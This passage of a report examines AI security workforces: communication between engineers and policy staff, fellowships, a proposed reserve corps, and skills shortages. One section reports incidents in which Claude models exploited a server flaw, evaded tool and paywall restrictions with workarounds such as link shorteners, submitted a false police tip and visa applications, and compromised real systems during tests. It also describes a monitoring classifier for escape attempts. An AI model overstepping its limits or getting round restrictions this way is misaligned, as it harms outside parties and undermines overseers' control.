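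That is evidence of both incomplete threat models and risks that no one is responsible for. But Mink and colleagues recruited participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, who may have weaker ties to a company's security team than permanent staff. They also aimed to identify the barriers and did not try to measure how common each one is.

Most of the people interviewed or surveyed in these early studies build or secure machine learning systems, so the studies provide a lot of evidence about the gap between those two groups but very little about lawyers, regulators or standards writers.

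### Newer evidence, including compliance staff

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* surveyed 12 professionals and tested whether their backgrounds were related to their concern about attacks on machine learning. Concern was significantly related to security education and work experience (p = 0.017 and 0.035), but not to either measure of a machine learning background (p = 0.101 and 0.056). If this is right, the people who build models are not especially likely to worry about attacks on them.

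The evidence is weak, however. Ten of the 12 people had worked in machine learning, leaving only two for comparison. The study also reports six such tests. If the tests were independent and no real relationships existed, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 26% (1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>). The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.8%. Neither security result meets that threshold, but one of the two privacy results does (p = 0.001).

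Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Responsible AI covers fairness, transparency, privacy, security and safety. The review found that data scientists and engineers often lacked training in explaining test results to managers, designers and compliance staff, while people with backgrounds in law, ethics or design struggled to turn policies into instructions that engineers could follow.

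Interview studies from 2021 to 2024 repeatedly found that many product managers and compliance professionals felt unprepared to describe the company's goals in terms developers could implement. In workshops on fairness testing, product managers and user researchers often underestimated the resources needed and the technical limits. More recent studies suggest that generative AI has widened the gap, because policy officers and other non-technical staff find it more opaque than older classifiers.

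More than 100 of the 161 papers also describe guidance that is too abstract for daily work. A company rule that a model must be "fair" gives a developer much the same problem as an order to protect weights "adequately". In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives, companies had trouble using published guidelines because the guidelines did not match the stages of system development.

Deng and colleagues draw most of their examples from fairness and from explaining models' decisions, so applying the findings to security requires some inference. A compliance officer who can't devise a test for fairness will probably struggle to devise one for security as well. But a red team can settle some arguments about security by breaking in, whereas people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is fair. Everyone who wrote the review had also published at least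 one paper that qualified for it, so they have expertise but also a stake in the conclusions.

### Did anyone measure security?

Nearly all of this research records what practitioners knew, believed or said they did. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. In *Comparative Insights*, five of the 12 professionals said they had encountered vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, which is closer to a security outcome. Grosse and colleagues asked about actual attacks, but found nothing in their sample that predicted which organisations were exposed to threats. None of these studies compared the security of teams that communicated well with teams that communicated badly.

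Research on ordinary software provides somewhat firmer evidence. Naiakshina and colleagues ran experiments that examined the programs students wrote. Mink and colleagues cite a survey of app developers which found that involving security experts was a key factor in more frequent security updates. Fewer than a quarter of the developers had access to them.

In January 2002, after a worm exploited an error in its web server software, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. The collaboration grew into a permanent process for writing secure software. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the number of reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of the company's database software.

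These are real outcomes, but they don't isolate the effect of communication. The developers gained expert colleagues but also two months without deadlines, and much else changed between the versions. The number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on how hard outsiders look for them. The figures concern two technical groups, so they aren't evidence about policy specialists. Misunderstandings between engineers and policy specialists plausibly make AI systems less secure, but that claim rests on reasoning and on people's accounts of their work.

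### Time, money and incentives

Perhaps the specialists understand each other well enough but lack the time or money to act. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review report that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff and had to fit their tests into product teams' schedules. In two recent studies, unreasonable deadlines limited practitioners to superficial tests for bias. Start-ups had even less capacity for this work because they were trying to survive.

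A lack of time can also be mistaken for poor communication skills. Appel cites a 2020 survey of 146 practitioners in which lack of time was the main reason for errors and gaps in software documentation. A policy specialist who receives a vague two-page description of a system may think its engineer can't write clearly, when the engineer had only an hour to write it.

Counting papers doesn't show which cause matters more. Deng and colleagues also found more than 120 papers in which practitioners lacked knowledge or training, so at least 81 of the 161 papers must report both problems (121 + 121 − 161). They cite only nine papers on difficulty communicating between technical and non-technical staff, though they may not have listed every paper that mentions it.

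The early studies give some support to each explanation. All 28 organisations in Microsoft's study considered AI security important, but only six would assign staff to it, which suggests that priorities were the problem. Yet one security analyst in the study dismissed attacks on machine learning as "futuristic", and a manager who hears that from a specialist has little reason to pay for defences. Grosse and colleagues found that expected targets have more defences, which fits both explanations, because companies may spend more when they understand the threat or when they have more to lose.

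People sometimes adopt AI tools despite knowing the risks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from security operations centres at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks, and they worried that colleagues who relied too much on the models would miss real attacks. They were still very willing to adopt the models and described competitive pressure that left few alternatives, so better explanations of the risks would probably not have changed their minds.

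Managers and analysts can also have different priorities. Thurner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which managers focused on performance figures, while analysts cared whether their tools were usable. A manager may reward analysts for closing alerts quickly even while knowing that this discourages careful investigation.

Opinion surveys are a poor way to discover the motives behind decisions about defending machine learning systems. The 12 professionals in *Comparative Insights* rated ethics as more important than money in these decisions. They may believe this, but people may also prefer to give that answer, and whoever sets the budget may disagree.

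Suppose a set of defences would delay a product and cost a company £5 million. The company estimates a 2% chance that someone will steal its model, which would cost the company £50 million and everyone else £500 million. The company's expected loss is £1 million, so a manager who considers only the company's interests will refuse to pay, however clearly the engineers explain the danger. The total expected loss is £11 million, so the defences are worth having. Someone has to change the company's costs, through a law, a subsidy or a customer's demands.

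Communication helps when the manager doesn't know about an existing incentive. If the company would face a £300 million fine for a theft it could have prevented, its expected loss rises to £7 million and the defences become worth buying. An engineer may not know about the fine, and a lawyer may not know that the defences exist. Deng and colleagues report similar cases in which practitioners won support by pointing to regulation or by showing managers that customers wanted models whose decisions they could understand. The review also warns that companies persuaded this way may do only what regulators and customers can see.

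Practitioners in the review's studies already worked beyond their formal roles, and some burned out. If they also had to write a plain-language summary of every test, without being relieved of other work, they could have less time for testing. To tell whether teams miss flaws because they lack time or because technical and policy specialists misunderstand each other, researchers would have to give some teams extra time and others a specialist who can translate between the two groups, then count the planted flaws that each team misses.

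## How can technical and policy specialists learn to work together?

An organisation can train individuals in both fields and rely on one person to see the whole problem. Or it can put specialists from each field in one team, agree on what their words mean and have them practise together, which relies on them to tell each other what they know in time. Few people are already trained in both fields, and Gekker and colleagues classed only three of their 14 workshop participants that way.

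### Fellowships, courses and degrees

The most thorough cross-training happens on the job. As of 2025, TechCongress, an American non-profit, places technologists in congressional offices for about a year, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know AI or another emerging technology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. Horizon first gives them some part-time training in how policy is made.

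People on a fellowship learn things that are hard to teach in a lecture. For example, an engineer might want a bill to define "AI agent" by how agents work. A more experienced colleague could explain that companies would then escape the law by changing the design, and that a definition based on what agents can do would last longer. The engineer could point out that the colleague's wording also covers a thermostat.

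Policy fellowships take specialists away from technical work for a year or more, in a field where methods change within months. Fellows who stay in policy for several years may end up describing systems that nobody builds any more. Outside organisations usually pay the fellows, so legislators get the expertise free, but the funders influence which experts are available.

Courses for officials are much shorter. Stanford University has run a three-day AI boot camp for congressional staff. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, has offered an AI training series with separate tracks for leaders, buyers and technical staff. An official can learn in three days to ask how many times a tester attacked a model and what counted as success, but probably not to judge whether the answers are good enough. The course could make officials more dangerous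 if they don't know this limit.

Engineers who want to learn policy can take a degree, such as the two-year master's in technology and policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A degree like this takes too long for most people with a job. A security engineer may need only an afternoon of training to learn which incidents the company must report, to whom, and which evidence to keep for the lawyers.

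It is hard to tell how well any of this works. As with LASR Labs, graduates' jobs are weak evidence of how well a selective programme teaches. A better test would compare congressional offices that received a fellow with offices that requested one but didn't get one. Without knowing which office wrote each bill, auditors could then count how many of its requirements they would be able to check.

### A reserve that trains together

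The Institute for Law & AI has proposed a reserve corps that would let people stay in their specialisms. Members would keep their jobs at companies, universities and non-profits. A small government office would recruit them by skill, arrange their security clearances in advance and call them up in a crisis. They would serve as "special government employees", a legal status that lets outsiders work for the government up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules than those for permanent staff.

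Former US officials interviewed for the proposal warned that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination. Their members come from different institutions and have rarely worked with each other or inside a federal response. Without regular joint training, they may be confused about who has authority over what, have different expectations of each other's roles and take too long to fit into government structures.

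The institute therefore suggests joint exercises, perhaps two a year, in which reservists and federal agencies work through a technically demanding crisis simulation. Afterwards, the reservists and agency representatives would discuss what went wrong and revise the response plans. The organisers could hold the exercises alongside large AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway.

In the case of the compromised guard on the power grid, a reservist from an AI company might find signs of a backdoor and tell the operators to switch the system off, because at her company whoever finds such a fault can order a shutdown. In a federal task force, she may have no authority to give orders. If she makes this mistake in an exercise, it causes only an awkward ten minutes, and the debriefing can then settle who may order a shutdown and who decides if that person can't be reached.

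Exercises also expose words that people use differently. If an engineer reports that a rogue agent is "contained", meaning it can't reach any more computers, an official may tell the public that the danger is over, even though the agent could still be deleting files on the computers it already controls. A glossary could define "contained", but people are more likely to remember the difference after acting on the wrong meaning in an exercise.

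Joint practice takes far less time than full cross-training. If a reserve of 200 members held two two-day exercises a year, the exercises would take 800 working days, about what three or four full-time employees work in a year. Giving each member a one-year fellowship would take 200 years of work.

The first difficulty with the reserve is deciding where in government to put it. The White House has prestige but little capacity to run operations, and its programmes may end if priorities change. The Department of Homeland Security has experience of emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies told the institute they would be less likely to join a programme it ran. NIST has technical expertise but little experience of crises, and its AI centre is small.

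Members' employers might also refuse to release them in a crisis, when the companies would need them most. A company whose model had caused the crisis might be eager to send people, because taking part in the response could protect its reputation. The government could bar those employees from certain information and decisions, but they may be the only people who know the model well. An exercise could help by settling in advance what they may explain and which decisions they must stay out of.

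The institute also considers contracts that keep experts on retainer and pay them only for the hours they work. These would avoid some of the conflict-of-interest rules, but the institute expects them to make joint drills harder to arrange.

The evidence for joint exercises is mostly testimony from former officials who saw such efforts firsthand but did not measure them. The NHS had not tested its plan for a cyberattack, so hospitals reported WannaCry to different bodies, which is consistent with the officials' warning. Neither the testimony nor the NHS case shows that two exercises a year are enough.

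### When Claude used real websites

A series of incidents at Anthropic illustrates what a mixed team has to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

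In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police department's email system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

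Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, so a faster legal review could have shortened the delay by at most nine days, or 11%.

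Anthropic says it told the police "as soon as our technical review was complete". That is an explanation about the order of the work, not about missing skills, and the incident doesn't show that a different team would have been faster. It does make it possible to list the work:

| Step | What the team must find out or do | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find the few harmful actions among millions of records | Log analysis and the design of automated searches |
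| Diagnosis | Establish why the model acted and what reached the other side | Machine learning, test design and web security |
| Legal assessment | Decide which laws and reporting duties apply | Criminal and administrative law |
| Notification | Tell the right people something they can act on | Knowledge of agencies, and plain writing |
| Repair | Prevent a repeat and help the recipient undo the harm | Security engineering, model training and liaison with the recipient |

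Detection required a huge search. Anthropic was already reviewing old tests because its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed a set that turned out to contain a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At one minute per transcript, that review would take a person about 77 years of full-time work.

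Someone also has to decide which tests to examine first. Novaknown reports that Anthropic began with its cybersecurity tests and left "lower-risk" scenarios, including the one with random websites, until last. That order makes sense if the main danger is hacking. A lawyer or former police officer might also have asked which tests could reach a form that starts an official process, and moved those up the list, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

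A diagnosis has to explain the instructions as well as the model. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. "Destructive", like "adequate", means different things to different specialists. An engineer thinks of deleted data, while a detective would surely include a false witness statement. A rule that allowed Claude to read pages but not submit any form would have left much less to interpretation.

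According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The false tip fits this description poorly, because nothing had blocked the task and no rule forbade the form. In another test, Claude had instructions to stop before the last step of a form, but several times submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. The causes therefore seem to include an incomplete rule, a wrong guess about a website and an attempt to get around a limit. Training Claude to respect limits would directly address only the last of these.

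The earlier break-ins had yet another cause. Anthropic and a testing partner misunderstood each other, and the test environment stayed connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude's instructions had described a simulation with no internet access. The misunderstanding was apparently between two technical organisations, so policy training would not have prevented it, but a joint check might have. Before a test starts, one side could try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment while the other watches.

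Legal assessment depends on the diagnosis. The White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic called them unintended and said their impact was minimal. Fraud usually requires an intention to deceive, so a lawyer would want to know what the company's staff knew and when. A machine learning specialist who reports that Claude was only producing example text has explained the model's behaviour, but the lawyer still needs to find out what the staff knew.

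The lawyer also has to work out what the company must report. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the task force's demand that AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and its warning that doing so is "not optional". The article adds that the task force did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The company also needs to know when "immediately" begins, because an engineer may start counting when the team has confirmed what happened, and an official when the first suspicious log appears.

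Liability can make a lawyer cautious about reporting early, because someone may later use mistakes in the report against the company. The task force has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent. If agencies do so, companies will have less reason to wait to report until they know everything.

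Philadelphia police say Anthropic stopped the test and added a further check on 28 September, the day it found the tip. The police did not hear about the tip until nine days later, and officers found it in their records after a meeting with Anthropic on 8 October. The date, the website and the text would probably have been enough for them to find it, without a full explanation of Claude's behaviour.

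A team could therefore send a short notice as soon as it knows that something false or harmful has reached an outside organisation, and a full one when the diagnosis is complete. A rule might, for example, require the short notice within 24 hours. The policy specialist has to know whom to contact and what that person can do with the information. Anthropic had to deal with several recipients, including the State Department, which learned on 8 October that a Claude model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form. An official told Curi and colleagues that none had been processed.

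Early notices can also waste people's time. If Anthropic had written to an outside organisation about even one in a thousand of its 9.2 million flagged transcripts, it would have sent 9,200 notices, most of them probably false alarms. A technical specialist has to confirm that a message really left the test before someone else sends a warning.

Anthropic first cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would be a good defence against the earlier break-ins, but it might not have stopped the false tip, since the model was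 supposed to be on the internet and did not try to escape.

The police department that received the tip also needs help, because the tip is now in its records and a detective reopening the case in ten years might take it for a real lead. Somebody has to make sure the record is removed or clearly marked. A police liaison officer would probably think of this, but an engineer concentrating on the model could easily overlook it.

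### Shallow generalists and slow teams

A good generalist could ask most of the questions in the table, but probably couldn't both design a search of 481 million transcripts and advise on the law of false reports. People who cover more fields have less time to become good at each one. The worst outcome is that a generalist with a little knowledge of a field wrongly overrules a specialist. A company that replaced its engineers and lawyers with people who had taken a short course in each field would probably lose more than it gained.

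Teams of specialists keep each member's depth of expertise but can be slow. Suppose diagnosis takes five days, legal assessment three and writing the notice two. If each specialist waits for the previous one to finish, the team needs ten days. If the lawyer and the writer start on the first day with whatever the engineers know, and correct their work as the engineers learn more, the team could finish soon after the fifth day. This works only if the engineers are willing to share uncertain findings and the lawyer understands how uncertain they are. Teams can practise both in exercises.

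Larger teams also have more pairs of people who might misunderstand each other. Five specialists form ten pairs, and eight form 28. A coordinator reduces this problem because everyone can report to one person. The coordinator needs some knowledge of every field but doesn't have to be an expert in any, so cross-training makes most sense for this job. A former fellow who has worked in both a laboratory and a government office would be a good choice. Work can stall while everyone waits for the coordinator, so a second person should be able to take over.

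The right mix of staff depends on the size of the organisation. A firm with 30 employees can't keep five specialists ready for an incident, and may do best with one engineer who knows the basic reporting duties and can call a lawyer. A leading AI company can afford a full team, and should train two or three people to help its technical and policy specialists work together. A government needs specialists rarely and of many different kinds, so a reserve is easier to justify than a permanent staff of the same size.

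Any of these organisations can run a drill to find out where its difficulty lies. The organisers could plant a record of an AI agent sending a false form to a dummy agency, tell nobody, and note when someone finds the record, when someone stops the agent and when the agency receives a notice it can use. They could repeat the drill six months later with a different fault. If the team takes 72 days to find the record and nine to report it, as in Philadelphia, it should improve its searches and monitoring before adding more training in law. If it finds the record in an hour but spends two weeks discussing whom to tell, its engineers and lawyers need more practice together.

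## Is there a shortage, and how is AI changing which skills are scarce?

A company may decide to hire someone better at searching logs after a drill shows that nobody notices a misbehaving agent for weeks. It is hard to find out whether such people are scarce. "Shortage" can mean that employers can't find the people they need, that they can't afford them, or that they want more staff than they have money for.

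### Millions of missing workers

For years the best-known measure of the cybersecurity shortage was the "workforce gap" published by ISC2, a non-profit association that certifies cybersecurity professionals. Its last estimate was that employers needed 4.8 million more people, on top of an active workforce of 5.5 million, according to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*. Ross (2025), in *Information Security Matters*, found three other figures in circulation, of 2.8, 3.5 and 4 million, and concluded that no one knows the exact number.

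ISC2 (2025) describes the workforce gap as the difference between the active workforce and the number of people needed. It estimated the gap partly from what survey respondents thought their teams lacked, so a manager who wanted five more analysts but had no money to hire them could add five to the gap without advertising any jobs. ISC2 dropped the estimate in 2025, explaining that respondents were now more worried about a lack of skills than a lack of staff.

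### Surveys of managers and staff

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) reports on an online survey of 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity where they work. Of these, 59% said their teams had critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. The 59% is a share of respondents rather than organisations, so a bank with 40 employees in the sample could be counted 40 times.

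AI was the most common skill need, named by 41% of respondents, ahead of cloud security at 36%. Asked which AI skills cybersecurity professionals should develop, respondents most often chose using AI to detect and respond to threats (42%), while 35% chose defending AI models from attack. Much of this "AI skills gap" is therefore about using new tools for ordinary security work, and the survey doesn't measure how many teams lack someone who can protect a model.

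Tight budgets seem to contribute to skills gaps about as much as a scarcity of candidates does. When asked why their teams lacked skills, 30% of respondents said their organisations couldn't find the right people, 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10% said they could find the people but not afford them. In the same survey, 39% reported hiring freezes and 24% reported layoffs in cybersecurity, and a fifth had received no pay rise in the past year. If cybersecurity staff in general were very scarce, employers would probably be raising their pay and keeping them, so the figures fit a shortage of particular skills better than a general shortage of people.

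SANS Institute's *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report* (2026), produced with the certification body GIAC, surveyed 947 people, most of them security leaders. Skills were the main workforce challenge for 60% and headcount for 40%, compared with 52% and 48% in 2025. Both pairs add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one, and a team with a slight skills problem and no headcount problem would count towards the 60%. This figure doesn't confirm ISC2's 59%, because the two come from different questions.

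The SANS survey is more useful for showing which jobs are hard to fill. Mid-level, senior or expert posts were the hardest to fill for 72% of respondents, and entry-level posts for only 4%. Of senior hires, 55% took six months or longer. The time taken to fill a post is better evidence of scarcity than a manager's opinion, although slow paperwork, such as a security clearance, can also lengthen it.

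### Counts of job advertisements

In the G7 countries, an average of 28.5% of cybersecurity job advertisements required AI skills from October 2025 to March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. These figures come from an analysis by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies, presented in Cisco's *Spotlight report* (2026).

The total number of cybersecurity advertisements grew by 9.5% over the same period. For every 100 advertisements in the first period, about 14 listed AI skills and 86 did not. Given that growth, an estimated 31 listed them a year later and 78 did not. The number listing AI skills more than doubled, while the number that didn't fell by about 9%.

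However, the consortium identified AI skills by searching for keywords, so an advertisement for an analyst who will use an AI assistant can count the same as one for an engineer who will guard model weights. Even among the advertisements it tagged as involving AI agents, more asked for automation in Python (55%) than for knowledge of model security (42%) or AI red-teaming (27%). The Social Cyber Institute warns in *AI Impacts on Cyber Security Workforces in the US, UK and Australia* (2026) that general claims about "AI skills" can hide the specific technical, governance and assurance abilities that a job needs.

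Pay is a better sign of scarcity than job advertisements, because an employer may fill an advertised post within a week. American cybersecurity advertisements that required AI skills offered a median salary 14.9% above the median for all cybersecurity advertisements. Employers seem to be competing for people with these skills, though some of the difference may arise because the jobs are more senior.

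Two narrower counts focus more closely on AI security. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute reported finding more than 2,500 active job advertisements for AI and machine learning security engineers in March 2026. The Social Cyber Institute reports that the number of British firms selling security for AI systems rose from 66 in early 2025 to 111 in 2026. Both figures suggest fast growth from a small base, but neither measures the supply of qualified engineers. If that supply grew just as fast, engineers would be no scarcer than before.

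### Experts whom the government can't easily hire

Interviews can explain why a particular employer doesn't get the workers it wants, though they can't measure the size of a shortage. The Institute for Law & AI interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and non-profits, and concluded that most of the expertise needed in an AI crisis is outside the US government. The government's teams are small and overextended, while the leading AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security.

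The government can't simply hire several hundred of them. Pay limits keep it from matching their salaries, and experts who leave a leading company may soon fall behind, because the most current knowledge comes from working on the newest models. That is why the institute concentrates on borrowing people for short periods. Each of the three most promising ways to do so has a drawback:

- Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let the government share the cost with the expert's employer, but exclude for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is.
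- Expert and consultant appointments are open to company staff, but the law bars appointees from doing work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work, but offer no way to share the cost.

Company staff often own shares or options that create a conflict of interest. An engineer might have to sell them to serve for a few weeks, and then accept limits on future work.

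These experts exist, so changing the rules would help the government more than training more experts would. The institute's first recommendation is that agencies list the AI security skills their staff already have, which suggests that the government doesn't know exactly what it lacks. The interviews show that one country's government has a serious difficulty, but they are weak evidence about companies, which can offer higher salaries and don't need these appointments.

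### Who produces the figures

Most of the organisations that measure the shortage also sell a remedy. ISC2 reports having more than 265,000 certified members and associates (ISC2, 2025) and is preparing a certificate in AI security. SANS sells courses and GIAC sells certificates, and their report says that employers most often validate skills through certificates. The AI Workforce Consortium's members include Cisco, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which sell AI and security products, and Indeed, which sells job advertising. The members aim to train 130 million people.

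Their numbers may still be right. The job site Indeed has the advertisements, and few organisations could survey 16,000 practitioners. But a commercial interest can influence which questions an organisation asks and which remedy it recommends. The surveys cover which skills are missing much more thoroughly than whether a simpler system would need fewer skilled people to run it.

ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, said in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) that hiring needs remain uncertain and that a bank and a hospital describe the same kind of job very differently. ISC2 announced the coalition in October 2026 and wants employers, standards bodies and government representatives to join. Beale said the coalition will write guidance on how to describe and fill AI security jobs, and hopes to have the first versions ready by spring 2027.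 It won't create a new standard or competency framework.

Standard job descriptions would make counts of job advertisements much more informative, because researchers could search for the work itself rather than the word "AI". Beale calls the coalition a "vendor-neutral convener", but he also expects ISC2's own certificate to help define the new roles.

### More flaws than people can fix

A better way to find out which skills are scarce is to see where work piles up. In 2026 it piled up behind AI systems that find software flaws. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search widely used software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Openwall (2026) recorded the count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives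 the one for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The number of flaws waiting for a patch tripled, even though the share patched doubled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in 164 days, or about three a day. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. They may well speed up, since many of the reports are recent. The backlog has probably grown by more than the table shows, because the November total leaves out duplicates that earlier totals included, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

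The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding separately. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard, though the ledger may be slow to show fixes. The ledger listed another 2,096 flaws, about nine in ten of the total, as reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed.

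Before anyone can repair a flaw, someone has to decide whether it is real and how much it matters. Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, but that rate includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. For example, a program may crash when it opens a damaged settings file, but this is hardly a security problem if only the administrator can change the file. Garrity writes that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

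Claude seems to find flaws more easily than it judges their severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Claude's ratings are therefore little help in deciding what to fix first. A person who knows how the software is used can consider whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and what they would gain.

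Anthropic calls independent human review "the rate limiting step". It has partly avoided this limit by sending 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. That raises the number of reports, but the maintainers then have to check them. Both open-source projects and companies' product security teams have told VulnCheck that the reports are overwhelming them.

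Some large companies are coping better. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies can pay engineers to do this work. The open-source backlog may therefore come as much from a lack of paid time as from a lack of skill, and training would not give volunteers more time to work on it.

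Anthropic makes the models that find the flaws, and VulnCheck sells a service that helps companies decide which flaws matter, so both have a commercial interest. Still, both companies' figures show that flaws are now found faster than they are fixed. Repair may not stay the bottleneck, because AI can write patches too. Google already uses an agent called CodeMender for this, and all seven finalists in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, built systems that find and patch flaws. Somebody still has to check that a patch removes the flaw without breaking the software. A student who learns only to find flaws is now competing with AI tools that do that work at low cost.

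### Knowing about security and forgetting to ask for it

Checking AI output has also become a larger part of the job inside companies. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 cybersecurity professionals who use AI at work. Over the past year, 65% said they had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% had spent more time reviewing AI output. Almost a quarter said their employers often expected them to act on output without fully understanding how the AI had produced it.

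In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched them complete security-relevant programming tasks with an AI assistant. No participant in the coding sessions mentioned security requirements in the first prompt, though some had described the relevant vulnerabilities only minutes earlier, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the omission.

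Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants shift security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer who writes a login page by hand has to decide how to store passwords, while one who asks an assistant for "a login page" gets working code with the storage method already chosen and has to notice that choice afterwards, often under time pressure. Participants also trusted routine and security-critical code about equally.

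The researchers sorted participants by whether they had started work before AI tools, adopted the tools in mid-career or always used them. These groups did not reliably differ in how securely they worked. The study had only 15 people across the three groups, so it could have missed a fairly large difference, and experience may still matter. It also had no group working without AI. Everyone used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and a newer assistant might add the protections without being asked.

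The remedy may be easier to teach than security itself. Some participants had already developed their own habits, such as limiting what the assistant may do, keeping a prompt template with security requirements, or asking whether any security concerns remain once the code works. Bappy and colleagues found these habits effective when engineers used them, but no employer or tool required them. They also cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. A company could put its security requirements in the assistant's standing instructions so that engineers don't have to remember them, but someone would still need to know which requirements to include.

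Checking an AI system's work still takes a grounding in security. An analyst who can't read a record of network traffic can't tell whether an AI system has misread it. In ISC2's 2026 survey, 62% of respondents did not think AI had reduced the need for foundational skills, while 26% thought it had. Certified professionals do, however, have a reason to defend the value of what they know.

### Where will the experts come from?

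Analysts traditionally learned to read such records in junior jobs, where they sorted through thousands of alerts and passed the worrying ones to a senior colleague. AI now does much of this sorting. The consortium found that the number of job advertisements with a senior title grew by 65% in the year to winter 2025–26, while the number with a junior title grew by 5.9%.

The contrast is less alarming than it looks. Only 6.7% of the advertisements had a senior title and 0.7% a junior one. The published figures imply that the number with neither, the other 92.6%, grew by between 5% and 7%, so junior titles kept pace with almost the whole market and senior titles were the exception. Many beginners' jobs are probably among the 92.6%, with titles such as "security analyst", and employers choose titles partly for marketing. Required years of experience would be a better measure, but most advertisements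 don't state them.

Other evidence does suggest that junior work is shrinking. In ISC2's 2026 survey, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level posts over the past year, and only 12% said it had increased it. SANS found that analysts were the most common target of AI-driven cuts, at 32%. The 32% is presumably a share of the organisations that made cuts, since only 16% of all respondents reported a smaller workforce. If so, only about 5% of organisations (0.32 × 0.16) have cut analyst posts because of AI so far.

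A fall in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of experts. Imagine a country with 1,000 experts, of whom 50 retire each year. If beginners need five years to become experts and half leave the field first, employers must hire 100 beginners a year to replace those who retire. If employers cut hiring to 60, the number of experts will stay the same for five years, because beginners hired before the cut will still be finishing their training. After that, the country will gain 30 experts a year and lose 50.

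No single company has much reason to prevent this. Junior staff used to do work that the company needed, which offset the cost of training them. Once AI does that work, training them becomes a net expense, and a competitor can hire them as soon as they are trained.

### Can AI shorten the path?

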